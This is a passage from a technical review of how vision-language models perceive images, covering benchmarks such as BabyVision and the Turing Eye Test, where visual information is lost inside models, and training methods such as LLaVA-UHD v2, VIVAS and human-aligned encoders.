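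Dahou and colleagues also tested two variants of the task that showed models where the odd object was. On the photographs, GPT-4o scored 47.3% when given the object's coordinates and 42.6% when the object had a red box drawn around it. Claude improved slightly, from 48.2% without help to 51.1% with coordinates and 53.9% with the box. If the models had mainly been failing to find the object, this help should have raised their scores much more. SalBench's photographs therefore seem to test how models classify a difference at least as much as whether they notice it.

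### Can a model have a patient's deficit?

Some researchers object to using human tests on AI at all. *Position* (2025) compares it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. A psychological test is calibrated on a particular population, and its scores may not mean the same thing outside that population. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) similarly argues that questions shown to measure an ability in people may not measure it in a model.

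Storrs says that a person with the models' Auckland scores would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow damage to the visual cortex. But patients with this condition usually have trouble recognising objects too, and the models don't. Some people reportedly recognise everyday objects but struggle with geometric or overlapping shapes, though Storrs calls this pattern "incredibly rare". *Intact reading in patients with profound early visual dysfunction* describes a partial parallel in patients who could still read despite severe problems with basic vision. A very low score on shape matching suggests difficulty with many everyday activities in a person, but it is a much weaker predictor of whether a model can recognise a cup.

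This objection counts against diagnosing models but not against comparing their accuracy with people's. Healthy adults can reliably say whether two lines are the same length, and the norms are a sound human baseline for that task whatever causes a model's mistakes. Tangtartharakul and Storrs conclude that an artificial system can become good at recognising objects without first mastering tasks that seem simpler to people.

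Another objection is that a model may have an ability but fail to show it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test because the wording is confusing, and notes that people often get practice questions when models don't. That was true in Auckland, where the online participants did three practice trials with feedback. In Percept-V, however, giving models a worked example lowered their average scores, and three examples cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from about 51% to 21.5%, because it confused details of the examples with the image it was asked about. Rewording the instructions made little difference to the two models tested. A lack of practice therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap, although models may need a different kind of practice from people.

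The same caution applies when a model passes. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) warn that researchers' human point of view can bias how they interpret a machine's results. A model could pass the length test by writing a short program that counts the pixels in each line. It would match or beat people on a test of low-level perception without comparing the lines visually.

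## Where visual information is lost inside the model, 2024 to 2026

Clinical tests show which visual tasks a model fails at, but not which part of the model causes the failures. To find that part, researchers can read the vectors that pass from the vision encoder through the connector to the language backbone, and can retrain one part while leaving the others unchanged. Between 2024 and 2026, different teams traced failures to nearly every stage.

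### Words hidden in pictures

*Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that visual information is lost in the encoder. In its Turing Eye Test, models must read text in 490 unusual images. In HiddenText, the details of a scene form large letters that appear when the viewer shrinks the picture. ColorBlind hides characters made of dots among other dots of confusing colours, like the plates in a test for colour blindness. 3DCaptcha bends and rotates characters in three dimensions, and ChineseLigatures fuses several Chinese characters into one.

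Fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, failed almost completely. On the first attempt, two models each read one of the 40 ligatures, and every other answer was wrong. Giving the models 32 attempts hardly helped. Given a HiddenText picture of a castle, Gemini looked for writing on the flags and walls, found none, and answered "castle".

The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on three of the tasks, updating different parts of the model each time. The table shows its first-attempt accuracy in per cent.

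| Parts trained | HiddenText | 3DCaptcha | ColorBlind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language backbone | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Connector | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Vision encoder | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Vision encoder and connector | 82.0 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| All three | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

The language backbone couldn't learn the tasks from the encoder's original output, so that output probably lacked the necessary information in any form the backbone could use, though the information may still have been present. With 32 attempts, the model read 14% of the ColorBlind images after its backbone was retrained, up from 1.3% before, so either a little information was reaching the backbone or the model had become better at guessing.

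Training the encoder didn't solve the problem either. The gains disappeared on images in other visual styles, which suggests that the encoder had learned these particular kinds of picture. On HiddenText, accuracy rose when the researchers shrank the images, which they interpret as a sign that models rely on coarse meaning. But they had designed the letters to appear at a small size, so shrinking the images would help a person too.

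Gao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that some loss is unavoidable. Let f(x) be the encoder's output for image x, z\* an ideal output containing exactly what the task needs, and z̃ the best possible reconstruction of f(x) from what the connector passes on. Then

‖z\* − z̃‖ ≤ ‖z\* − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − z̃‖.

The first term on the right is the encoder's shortfall and the second is the connector's. If similar visual features call for similar answers, the error in the answer is at most a constant times their sum. This upper bound doesn't show that there must be an error. To get a lower bound, the researchers assume that the connector gives almost the same vectors to images that differ in geometry but not in meaning.

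Their own experiment fits poorly with that assumption. Training only the encoder raised accuracy to between 87% and 94%, with the connector and language backbone unchanged. Those two parts can evidently carry and use fine visual detail when the encoder supplies it in a suitable form.

### Which colour goes with which shape

An encoder may represent everything in a picture except which features belong together. If a picture contains a green square and a red circle, the list "red, green, square, circle" covers all the colours and shapes, but it would equally fit a red square and a green circle. Cognitive scientists call the task of keeping each object's features together the binding problem. People usually solve it by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer too quickly to do that, they sometimes report a red square that wasn't there.

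In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested whether models make errors of this kind. They first gave GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini 1.5 model a classic search task, in which the model says whether a target is present among 4 to 50 other objects. In the easy version, the target was a green circle among red circles. In the hard version, it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it.

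All four models were perfect at the easy version, regardless of the number of objects. In the hard version, they were about 90% accurate with five objects and much worse with more. People show a similar pattern when they must answer fast. With more time, people remain accurate but take longer as the number of objects grows. Only the patterns can be compared, because experiments on people usually measure reaction time, and Campbell and colleagues could measure only the models' accuracy.

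The researchers found a similar limit in counting. People can tell at a glance how many objects there are up to about four to six, and need to count beyond that. The models were very accurate for up to five objects and much less accurate from six onwards. Image generators had a similar limit when asked to draw a set number of animals or foods.

Counting was most accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, and least accurate when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, which is weaker when objects have different features and so overlap less in the model's internal representation. The prompt may also have contributed. Models had to describe the image before giving a number, and it is easier to list a red star, a blue circle and so on than to list nine identical stars without skipping or repeating any. The limit is also not fixed,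 because in BlindTest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted circles perfectly once they no longer overlapped.

Campbell and colleagues take binding errors as evidence that models have reusable representations of colour and shape. A system with a separate representation for every combination of ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 of them and would never mix up two objects' features. A system that represents colours and shapes separately needs only 20 and can handle new combinations, but it can attach a colour to the wrong shape. The experiments measured only what the models answered or drew, so they don't show whether the mixing happens in the encoder or later.

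### Information the language backbone doesn't use

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from the Turing Eye Test. They compared open vision-language models with a direct readout of their vision encoders on six tasks, such as judging depth and matching points. For a matching question like BLINK's, a simple program can pick the candidate point whose encoder vector is most similar to the reference point's, without using a language model. The full models did much worse than the direct readout, and often little better than chance.

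The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that visual information fades as it passes through the model, but probes trained on the visual representations at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder readout. The second was that the models misunderstood the prompt. Adding one, five or ten trainable vectors to the start of the input helped a little, but the benefit soon levelled off.

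The third explanation was that the language backbone makes poor use of the visual information it receives. When the researchers trained the encoder, the connector and the backbone separately, training the backbone helped most. It also increased attention to the image and weakened the models' tendency to choose particular answer letters. Before this training, the models' choices resembled those they made without an image.

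A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model can use it. The readout may also have had an easier task. A program can be given the locations of the marked points, whereas a vision-language model has to find the marks and read their labels. GPT-4V sometimes misplaced the circles in BLINK, so this extra step may explain some of the difference between encoder and model.

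Other work supports the finding that visual information survives inside the backbone. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the best of the backbone's internal visual vectors compared well with strong vision encoders at matching points. Choosing the best vectors shows the backbone at its best, but they could not have done well if the information had disappeared. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026), models' early layers attended mainly to the text, while later layers often attended to the right part of the image even when the answer was wrong. This fits the BlindTest researchers' finding that models misread detail their encoders had captured.

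### BabyVision and the limits of words

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, suggest why a model might fail to use what its encoder registers. Their benchmark, BabyVision, has 388 questions based on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. The table shows the percentage scores of 16 adults and three models in the benchmark's four categories. Model scores are averages of three runs.

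| Category | Example | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | Finding the shadow that matches a figure | 92.3 | 46.2 | 27.3 | 23.3 |
| Visual tracking | Following one line through a tangle | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 16.9 |
| Spatial perception | Counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 20.9 |
| Visual pattern recognition | Working out how a figure rotates | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 29.4 |
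| All questions | | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 22.2 |

The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These age comparisons are only rough, because all the children came from one school and each of the 20 questions is worth five points. The scores date from January 2026, and systems that re-inspect parts of the image have since improved on them.

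Chen and colleagues describe four ways in which models fail:

- They lose fine detail, such as the exact curve of a missing puzzle piece.
- They lose track of a line's identity. In one puzzle, lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini switched lines at a crossing and sent the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.
- They can't picture a three-dimensional object from another side, and instead reason in words about the height of each column.
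- They mistake surface features for the rule behind a pattern, for example by following the colours when the structure is what changes.

The researchers attribute all four to what they call the verbalization bottleneck. They say models translate an image into language before reasoning about it, and information "that cannot be faithfully expressed in language is lost". Taken literally, this is wrong about many of these models, because the visual tokens in models like LLaVA and Qwen3-VL can hold details that no one could easily put into words. The claim is more plausible if it means that training on captions teaches the model to keep or use mainly what people describe, or that details disappear once the model starts to reason in writing. Kanade and Ganu found some support for the second reading, since asking models to reason step by step sometimes made them worse at tasks that depend on seeing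 a whole pattern.

Chen and colleagues' training experiment gives the claim only weak support. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 1,400 similar questions with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its visual tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggest that the training mostly encourages longer reasoning in words, which is least useful for following a line. However, judging by the scores, there are only about 83 tracking questions, so the fall amounts to one question. Within that category, the model also got better at metro maps and worse at connecting lines. Fine-grained discrimination improved by 6.7 points, even though matching shapes should also be hard to put into words.

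If words were the main obstacle, models that answer by drawing should do better at following lines. The researchers tested this with image generators on 280 adapted questions. Nano Banana Pro, the best of them, got 18.3% right overall and failed every maze and every line-connecting puzzle. These generators may process a maze correctly but be unable to draw the route accurately, so their failure doesn't rule out words as the main obstacle. Gemini 3 Pro's results are harder to reconcile with that explanation, because the model answered in words yet scored 83.3% on one type of line-following question where most other models scored close to zero.

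A proper test would need a measure of how hard each picture is to describe that doesn't depend on how models perform. For example, one person could describe the picture to another who can't see it, and experimenters could record how often the listener answers the question correctly. If models lose information because it is hard to put into words, they should fail mainly on the pictures that listeners get wrong. Researchers could also train a probe to find where a tangled line ends from the backbone's internal vectors. If the probe succeeded when the model failed, the model would not have dropped the information for lack of words. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues used probes this way for depth and matching points, which are also hard to describe, and found that the information was still there.

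### When the model recognises the object but doesn't know the answer

Some wrong answers about images have little to do with seeing. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require a fact about something in a picture, such as where a moth is native. They removed every question that any of their four open models could answer when given a blank image, which left 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals.

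For each picture, they asked the model whether it showed the correct subject, for example a pale tussock moth, and asked the same about three wrong alternatives of the same general type. They counted the subject as recognised only if the model got all four answers right, which would happen about 6% of the time with random guessing. If the model recognised the subject but had answered the original question incorrectly, they repeated that question with the subject's name included. The table gives the range across the four models, in per cent.

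| Result | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
| Recognised it, and answered correctly only when given the name | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Recognised it, but was wrong even when given the name | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |

The most common failure was therefore a missing fact, though the method probably overstates how common this was because the alternatives were chosen at random. A model might accept "pale tussock moth" and reject three unrelated insects without being able to tell the moth from a similar species. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the check even if it identifies the subject too coarsely, and they don't treat their categories as proof of what caused each error.

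The middle row describes a different problem, in which the model recognises the subject and knows the fact but doesn't connect the two. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues describe answering such a question as two steps, identifying the subject from the image and then recalling the fact. According to Vo and colleagues' account of this work, the model identifies the subject after the layers that retrieve facts, so those layers can't use it. Having the model write the subject's name before it answers helps, because the name is then available from the first layer.

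### Better answers without the picture

In *DISSECT*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar failure in school science. They collected 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions with diagrams, and gave each question to the models in five forms. In the most informative form, the model first describes the diagram, then answers from its description with the image removed. The integration gap is the model's accuracy in this form minus its accuracy when given the image and question together. A positive gap means the model did better with its description than with the image.

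The table shows chemistry scores in per cent for an open model and a commercial model. The step-by-step condition and the condition that keeps the image alongside the description are controls.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 21.6 | 24.3 |
| Image with the question printed on it | 54.7 | 62.4 |
| Image and question | 63.8 | 71.2 |
| Image and question, with an instruction to think step by step | 65.9 | 74.6 |
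| Its own description, the question and the image | 65.1 | 72.4 |
| Its own description and the question, without the image | 69.4 | 72.0 |
| Image with labels added by people, and the question | 75.3 | 79.1 |

The integration gap was 5.6 points for Qwen and 0.8 for GPT-5. It was positive for every open model, but smaller in the larger ones. Qwen gained much less from thinking step by step than from using its description alone, so extra reasoning accounts for only part of the gap. Having two chances to work on the problem is also unlikely to fully explain the benefit, because giving Qwen the image again along with the description lowered its score by 4.3 points.

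Kukreja and colleagues blame the connector and the attention between image and text. The experiment doesn't show that these are the cause, since the language backbone may have been trained much more on answering science questions from text. It is also unclear how the commercial models avoid the problem, though the researchers note that these models may generate an internal description of the image before answering.

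Better perception would also help. With labels added by people, Qwen scored a further 5.9 points higher than with its own description, and GPT-5 scored 7.1 points higher. Some of this gain may not come from better perception, because a label such as "hydroxyl group" nearly gives away the answer to a question about which group the diagram shows.

These results also limit where the verbalization bottleneck applies, since whether words lose the important information depends on the question. Turning chemistry diagrams into words helped open models, presumably because words can capture what matters about a benzene ring, but descriptions alone did not help on BLINK.

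### How the diagnoses can all be partly right

The Turing Eye Test and *Hidden in plain sight* seem to contradict each other, because training the encoder solved one set of tasks and training the backbone helped most with the other. A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose the encoder supplies the necessary detail for a fraction e of the images, and the backbone uses it correctly for a fraction u of those. Ignoring lucky guesses, the model's accuracy is

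p = e × u.

If e is 0.02 and u is 0.9, accuracy is 1.8%. A perfect backbone would raise it only to 2%, while an encoder with e = 0.95 would raise it to about 86%. If e is 0.9 and u is 0.3, accuracy is 27%. A perfect encoder would raise it only to 30%, while a backbone with u = 0.9 would raise it to 81%. Training the weaker component helps most, and which one is weaker depends on the task. Training mostly on ordinary images does little to teach an encoder to treat the details of a castle as letters, whereas encoders such as DINOv2 are already good at matching points.

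Gao and colleagues' results show that the same model's weak point depends on the task. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL on three conventional benchmarks, which involve reading text, solving geometry problems and answering questions about simple 3D scenes, it learned at a similar rate whichever parts they trained. Only the Turing Eye Test required changes to the encoder.

The stages of a vision-language model can compensate for one another. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tested three models with CLIP encoders by restricting the exchange of information between image patches, so that each visual token reflected less of its surroundings. The language backbone largely recovered the lost performance. A weakness in the encoder can therefore go unnoticed on tasks where the backbone can fill in what is missing.

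## Building several levels of vision into the model, 2024 to 2026

Because models lose visual information at different stages, researchers have tried changing different parts of them. Some give the language backbone finer visual features. Others change what the model predicts during training, which images it treats as alike, or what it trains on. These changes all require new training, unlike methods that let an existing model look at an image again. Such a change may improve perception at several levels, or improve one ability and weaken another.

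### Mixing two encoders

The MMVP researchers gave the language backbone features from both CLIP and DINOv2, either by blending the two sets of vectors or by alternating them in the input. Alternating them improved MMVP scores without weakening the model's ability to follow instructions.

According to *LLaVA-UHD v2* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), other models such as Eagle also combine several encoders, by shrinking their outputs and joining them together. Zhang and colleagues object that running several encoders takes more computation and that resizing their outputs loses detail.

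A later experiment suggests that extra features may not help much on their own. In *VIVAS*, Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with SigLIP2, an encoder that learns from captions as CLIP does. They then trained a version that also received features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Scores rose by at most 0.4 points on three benchmarks and fell by up to 1.2 on three others, with the largest drop in locating a described object. They suggest that training a model only to produce text does little to make it learn fine visual detail, and that DINOv3's vectors, which have no connection to words, may make SigLIP2's harder to interpret. The experiment tried only one way of combining encoders and didn't include MMVP, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

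### A pyramid of features in LLaVA-UHD v2

LLaVA-UHD v2 uses a single CLIP encoder and derives finer features from its output. Its predecessor, LLaVA-UHD, cut large images into slices, much as LLaVA-NeXT does. Version 2 replaces the connector with one that works in two main steps.

The first step builds what Zhang and colleagues call an inverse semantic pyramid. For a slice of 336 by 336 pixels, the connector enlarges CLIP's 24 × 24 grid of vectors to 48 × 48 and then to 96 × 96. Stretching the grid alone would add no detail, so the connector also consults the image:

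F^(l+1) = Conv( Up(F^l) ; Θ(I^(l+1)) ).

Here F⁰ is CLIP's grid, Up enlarges a grid, and Conv filters the result. The filter's weights, Θ, come from the image I at the matching resolution, so edges and textures in the image shape the finer grid. The researchers train this step by minimising

½ Σ ‖F⁰ − Down(F^l)‖², for l = 1 and 2.

Either of the larger grids, when shrunk again, should therefore closely match CLIP's original grid. This constraint keeps CLIP's vectors connected to words. In the photograph of the coffee cup, each cell of CLIP's grid covers 5 centimetres of the kitchen, and each cell of the finest grid covers 1.25 centimetres, close to the width of the gap between the cup and the table's edge.

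The three grids together hold 12,096 vectors (576 + 2,304 + 9,216), too many to pass on for every slice. The second step therefore divides each grid into 144 windows (12 × 12), so that corresponding windows cover the same part of the image. For each part, a learned query takes between six and nine samples from each grid and combines them into one visual token. The language backbone receives 144 tokens per slice, a quarter of the number in LLaVA-1.5. Each token covers a larger area but can draw on both CLIP's general description of it and the finer detail. The model then arranges the tokens from all the slices by their position in the original image, so that neighbouring areas stay together even if a cut ran between them.

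LLaVA-UHD v2 beat LLaVA-UHD by an average of 3.7% on 14 benchmarks. The gain was 9.3% on DocVQA (questions about scanned documents), 5.7% on locating described objects, and 3.4% on a test with high-resolution images. These tasks depend on small print, small objects or exact positions, so the pyramid seems to help with fine detail.

The pyramid may not add several levels of perception. Its levels are different scales of the same CLIP features, and its training does not require them to show which surface lies in front or which lines belong together. Zhang and colleagues also found that a pyramid built by simple interpolation still helped, though less than one guided by the image. Interpolation adds no information from the image, so part of the gain must come from how the connector gathers features rather than from recovered detail. The method adds computation in the connector but keeps the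 backbone's input short.

### Predicting the picture as well as the words

During ordinary training, a vision-language model predicts only text. Kan and colleagues argue that it can therefore discard any visual detail the text doesn't require. Their method, VIVAS, makes the model predict the image too. *Youtu-VL*, from the same Tencent laboratory, introduced this approach in January 2026, and *VIVAS* followed in September with more tests of why it works.

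A language model predicts text by choosing each token from a fixed vocabulary, so the researchers first needed a vocabulary for images. They trained a separate program to supply one. It passes the image through DINOv3, which preserves boundaries and spatial structure well, and SigLIP2, whose features correspond more closely to words. It then combines them using

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q comes from DINOv3's vectors, K and V come from SigLIP2's, and d is the length of each key vector. For each patch, the DINOv3 vector thus determines which information to take from SigLIP2. The program joins the result to DINOv3's own features and replaces each combined vector with the nearest of 150,000 learned entries. The number of that entry, or visual code, plays the same role as a word in the text vocabulary. The program learns its entries by rebuilding images from the codes alone, so the codes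 have to preserve what an image looks like.

The vision-language model still receives ordinary visual tokens from SigLIP2, which avoids losing detail by rounding them to the nearest code. But during pre-training it has to predict the next visual code as well as the next piece of text. The loss is

L = −Σ log P(tᵢ | everything before) − 0.5 Σ log P(vⱼ | everything before),

where tᵢ is a text token and vⱼ a visual code. A model that guessed evenly among the visual codes would have a loss of ln 150,000, or about 11.9, for each one, before the weight of 0.5. If it gave the correct code a probability of 10%, the loss would be about 2.3. A detail that no caption mentions, such as the cup's distance from the table's edge, can now affect the loss.

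Kan and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with and without visual targets. The version trained with visual targets scored higher on all 39 benchmarks, although eight of these are variants of one task, locating a described object. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, and those of a Qwen3-VL model of the same size.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Without visual targets | With visual targets | Qwen3-VL 4B |
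|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench 2D | Counting and position in photographs | 74.2 | 80.4 | 79.1 |
| CV-Bench 3D | Depth and distance in photographs | 87.7 | 93.0 | 92.4 |
| RefCOCO | Locating a described object | 88.1 | 93.6 | 90.7 |
| BlindTest | Crossing lines, touching circles and other simple drawings | 85.4 | 88.9 | 71.9 |
| BLINK | Depth, matching points and other vision problems | 62.7 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
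| MMBench (English) | General questions about images | 83.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| DocVQA | Reading documents | 94.1 | 94.4 | 95.3 |

The gains were largest in counting, position and depth, which are low- or mid-level abilities, and scores on general questions rose slightly. These results are better evidence of improvement at several levels than those for LLaVA-UHD v2. But the BLINK score rose by only 1.6 points and remained below Qwen3-VL's. On BlindTest, the version without visual targets was already 13.5 points ahead of Qwen3-VL, so most of the lead came from something other than those targets, perhaps the training data. Predicting visual codes also evidently did little to stop the model relying on what it expected to see, since its score on VLMsAreBiased, which uses altered pictures of familiar things, rose from 18.3% to only 22.2%.

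Kan and colleagues tested the case for several levels more directly by comparing different kinds of visual code in shorter training runs. Codes learned only by reconstructing images lowered the scores on all 12 benchmarks, and codes based only on SigLIP2 made little difference. The combined codes raised all 12 scores, by up to 6.5 points. Visual detail and meaning therefore seem to work better together than separately as training targets. However, the researchers didn't test codes based only on DINOv3, so the combination may not have been necessary.

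The timing of the visual targets also mattered. On VisuLogic, a set of visual puzzles, the model scored 23.1% without them and 25.7% with them in pre-training. Keeping them in the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions reduced the score to 23.6%. Kan and colleagues think the two kinds of training interfere with each other at that stage. The finished model takes 3.8% longer to respond because of its larger vocabulary. Training also takes more work, because someone has to build the visual vocabulary and the model has more to predict.

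*Youtu-VL* also trains the model to produce depth maps and to mark which object occupies each part of an image. For depth, it divides distances from half a metre to 100 metres into 1,000 steps, each about 0.5% farther than the last. The model scores every step at each image position, and software takes the highest-scoring step as the depth. The scores come from the language backbone, so the model runs without a separate depth program, although specialist depth models supplied some of the training labels. This gives the model an explicit mid-level task, but like the adapted video generator, it may not use its maps when answering in words.

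### Separate experts for images and text

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (November 2026) changes how the language backbone processes images and text. Unlike the original *Youtu-VL*, it describes no visual codes or loss for predicting them, so it doesn't show whether visual targets work in a larger model.

The model is a mixture of experts, which means that most layers contain many small networks and use only a few for each token. Each of these layers has 128 experts open to both kinds of token, and a router chooses eight. It also has one expert that processes every text token and another that processes every visual token. The layer's output for token t is

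yₜ = Σ wₑ Fₑ(xₜ) + F_m(xₜ),

where the sum covers the eight chosen experts, wₑ is the weight given to each, and F_m is the expert for that type of token. The researchers reason that images and text have such different statistics that they may interfere with each other in a single shared expert. The extra expert takes up memory but adds no computation per token, since each token uses only one of the two.

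*Youtu-VL 2.0* doesn't compare this design with a version that has one common expert, so the design's benefit is unknown. The finished base model averaged 63.2% on 25 benchmarks, against 63.8% for a Qwen3.5 model of similar size. Among the five models tested, it scored highest on two benchmarks of real-world and spatial questions. But it scored 82.2% at locating described objects, compared with 90.4% for Qwen3.5, and its developers acknowledge it also lags at reading dense text.

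The developers reduced this weakness with a change unrelated to vision. They altered how much long training examples counted towards the loss, and accuracy at locating described objects rose by 4.8 points, while most other visual scores hardly changed. This gain is nearly as large as the 5.5-point gain on the corresponding test in *VIVAS*. A gain in locating objects is therefore weak evidence that a model sees better in general.

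The developers' comparison of encoders is more informative. They first trained the model with a small network that feeds pixels almost directly into the backbone, and its average on visual benchmarks levelled off at about 38%. At the first checkpoint after they switched to a pre-trained Qwen3-VL encoder, the average was 45.3%, and the text average hardly changed. In a smaller experiment, where the encoder and the simple network both started from random values, the encoder had little or no advantage, so its advantage in the larger model probably came from what it had already learned about images. The backbone had not made up for the lack of that knowledge after training on 4 trillion tokens of mostly text.

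### Learning which images people find similar

An encoder can also learn directly from human judgements. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used an odd-one-out task like MOCHI's, but with people's judgements in place of correct answers. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat, because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

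An encoder can do this task without producing any words. A program calculates the similarity of each pair of images by multiplying their vectors together (the dot product), finds the most similar pair, and takes the remaining image as the odd one out. The similarities also give a probability for each choice. If S_ab is the similarity of images a and b, the probability that they are the matching pair is

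exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)].

Suppose the similarity is 2 for the fox and cat, 1 for the fox and starfish, and 0 for the cat and starfish. The encoder chooses the starfish as the odd one out with a probability of about 67%, the cat with 24% and the fox with 9%. Researchers can use these probabilities to train a model to be uncertain where people disagree.

The human judgements came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. It has many choices but only 1,854 images, so a large encoder trained on it directly would fit those images too closely and forget much of what it knew. Muttenthaler and colleagues got round this in three steps:

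1. They left a SigLIP encoder unchanged and trained a small adapter on its output to match people's choices and their estimated uncertainty. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of test items, when disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%.
2. The teacher then judged 10 million sets of three images drawn from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Most of the sets used in training contained two images from one group of similar pictures and one from another.
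3. Finally, they trained other encoders, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

To test the students, the researchers collected new human judgements at three levels of abstraction. The table shows the percentage of times the encoders chose the same image as most people. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| Comparison | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
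| Between broad categories, such as animals and vehicles | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two images from one class and one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest gains came in comparisons between broad categories. The students' scores on these comparisons exceeded the level of agreement among people because the answer key is the majority's choice, which an individual often doesn't share. The encoders also became less certain on the broad comparisons that took people longest. Two Gemini models scored about the same as the better encoders had before training, or slightly higher, but substantially lower than the students.

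The training also helped with practical tasks. Given a single labelled example of each class, the students classified images more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did up to 9.5 percentage points better on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

All three levels in this study concern what objects are, so by the usual definitions they fall within high-level perception. The main tests don't cover length, position or depth. Training also changed where one encoder placed lizards, from near plants that shared their colour and texture to near other animals. That makes it easier to recognise a lizard as an animal, but could make colour and texture harder to recover from the vectors.

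The students are also encoders, and the study didn't build them into vision-language models, so it doesn't show whether such models would answer questions better. An aligned encoder should take no more compute to run than the original, but a language backbone would probably need further training to use the rearranged vectors. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that people differ, make mistakes and judge similarity according to context, which their models ignore. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem of context.

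### Learning from views, videos and screens

Some researchers want to change what models learn from. Cambrian-S, a 2025 project on video, sets out a sequence of stages: naming what is visible, remembering events, inferring three-dimensional space, and predicting what will happen. This resembles the argument for multi-level perception, but it adds memory and time, which models can't learn from a single photograph.

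VGGT learned from many views of each scene and matched people on MOCHI, which tests one of these abilities. This is strong evidence that a model can gain a missing mid-level ability from experience, but a vision-language model would still have to learn to use what such training provides.

In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (October 2026), Yao, Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on computer screens to find the button or other element that an instruction refers to. They generated the screens from code, so they could easily get the exact position of every element. Before answering, a model could crop and enlarge up to three parts of the screen.

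The models first learned to imitate successful examples from a larger model, then trained with reinforcement learning. They earned a reward of 1 for pointing to the right element and smaller rewards for useful crops. One of the smaller rewards was based on how well the best crop matched the target, scored as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Each crop subtracted 0.05 from this score. Repeating a crop or ending with a worse one also reduced the reward. If a model made two crops, the second scored 0.6, and the final answer was correct, the crops would earn 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.10), or 0.15.

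Compared with imitation alone, this practice raised accuracy on a hard test of professional software from 78.6% to 80.4% for one model and from 75.0% to 81.2% for the other. Their scores on PerceptionBench, which tests ten visual abilities without using screens, rose by about 3 and 7 points respectively. The first model also improved on charts and high-resolution photographs. But when the researchers rewarded only the final answer, the model got better at finding screen elements and worse on PerceptionBench. Improving at the practised task therefore did not always improve perception elsewhere, as Ghosh and colleagues had found when they trained a model on simple shapes. Even with the full set of rewards, the first model's accuracy on office software fell from 90.0% to 87.8%.

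Yao and colleagues kept the vision encoder and connector fixed and trained only the language backbone. The models therefore learned where to look and how to use what they saw, while the encoder's abilities stayed the same. Enlarging a small area still gives the encoder more pixels for that area, which can make up for its coarse view of the whole image. Every answer takes more computation, because each crop adds another image to process and the model has to reason about where to look next.

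## Letting the model look again, 2025 and 2026

Yao and colleagues had to train their models to enlarge parts of a screen. Another approach avoids this extra training by changing only how the model inspects a picture. A standard vision-language model encodes the picture once, at one scale, but software can blur, shrink, enlarge or crop it, or run part of the model a second time. People similarly examine a picture through a series of eye movements, because they see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, and they may squint or step back to take in the whole.

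### Squinting at a hidden figure

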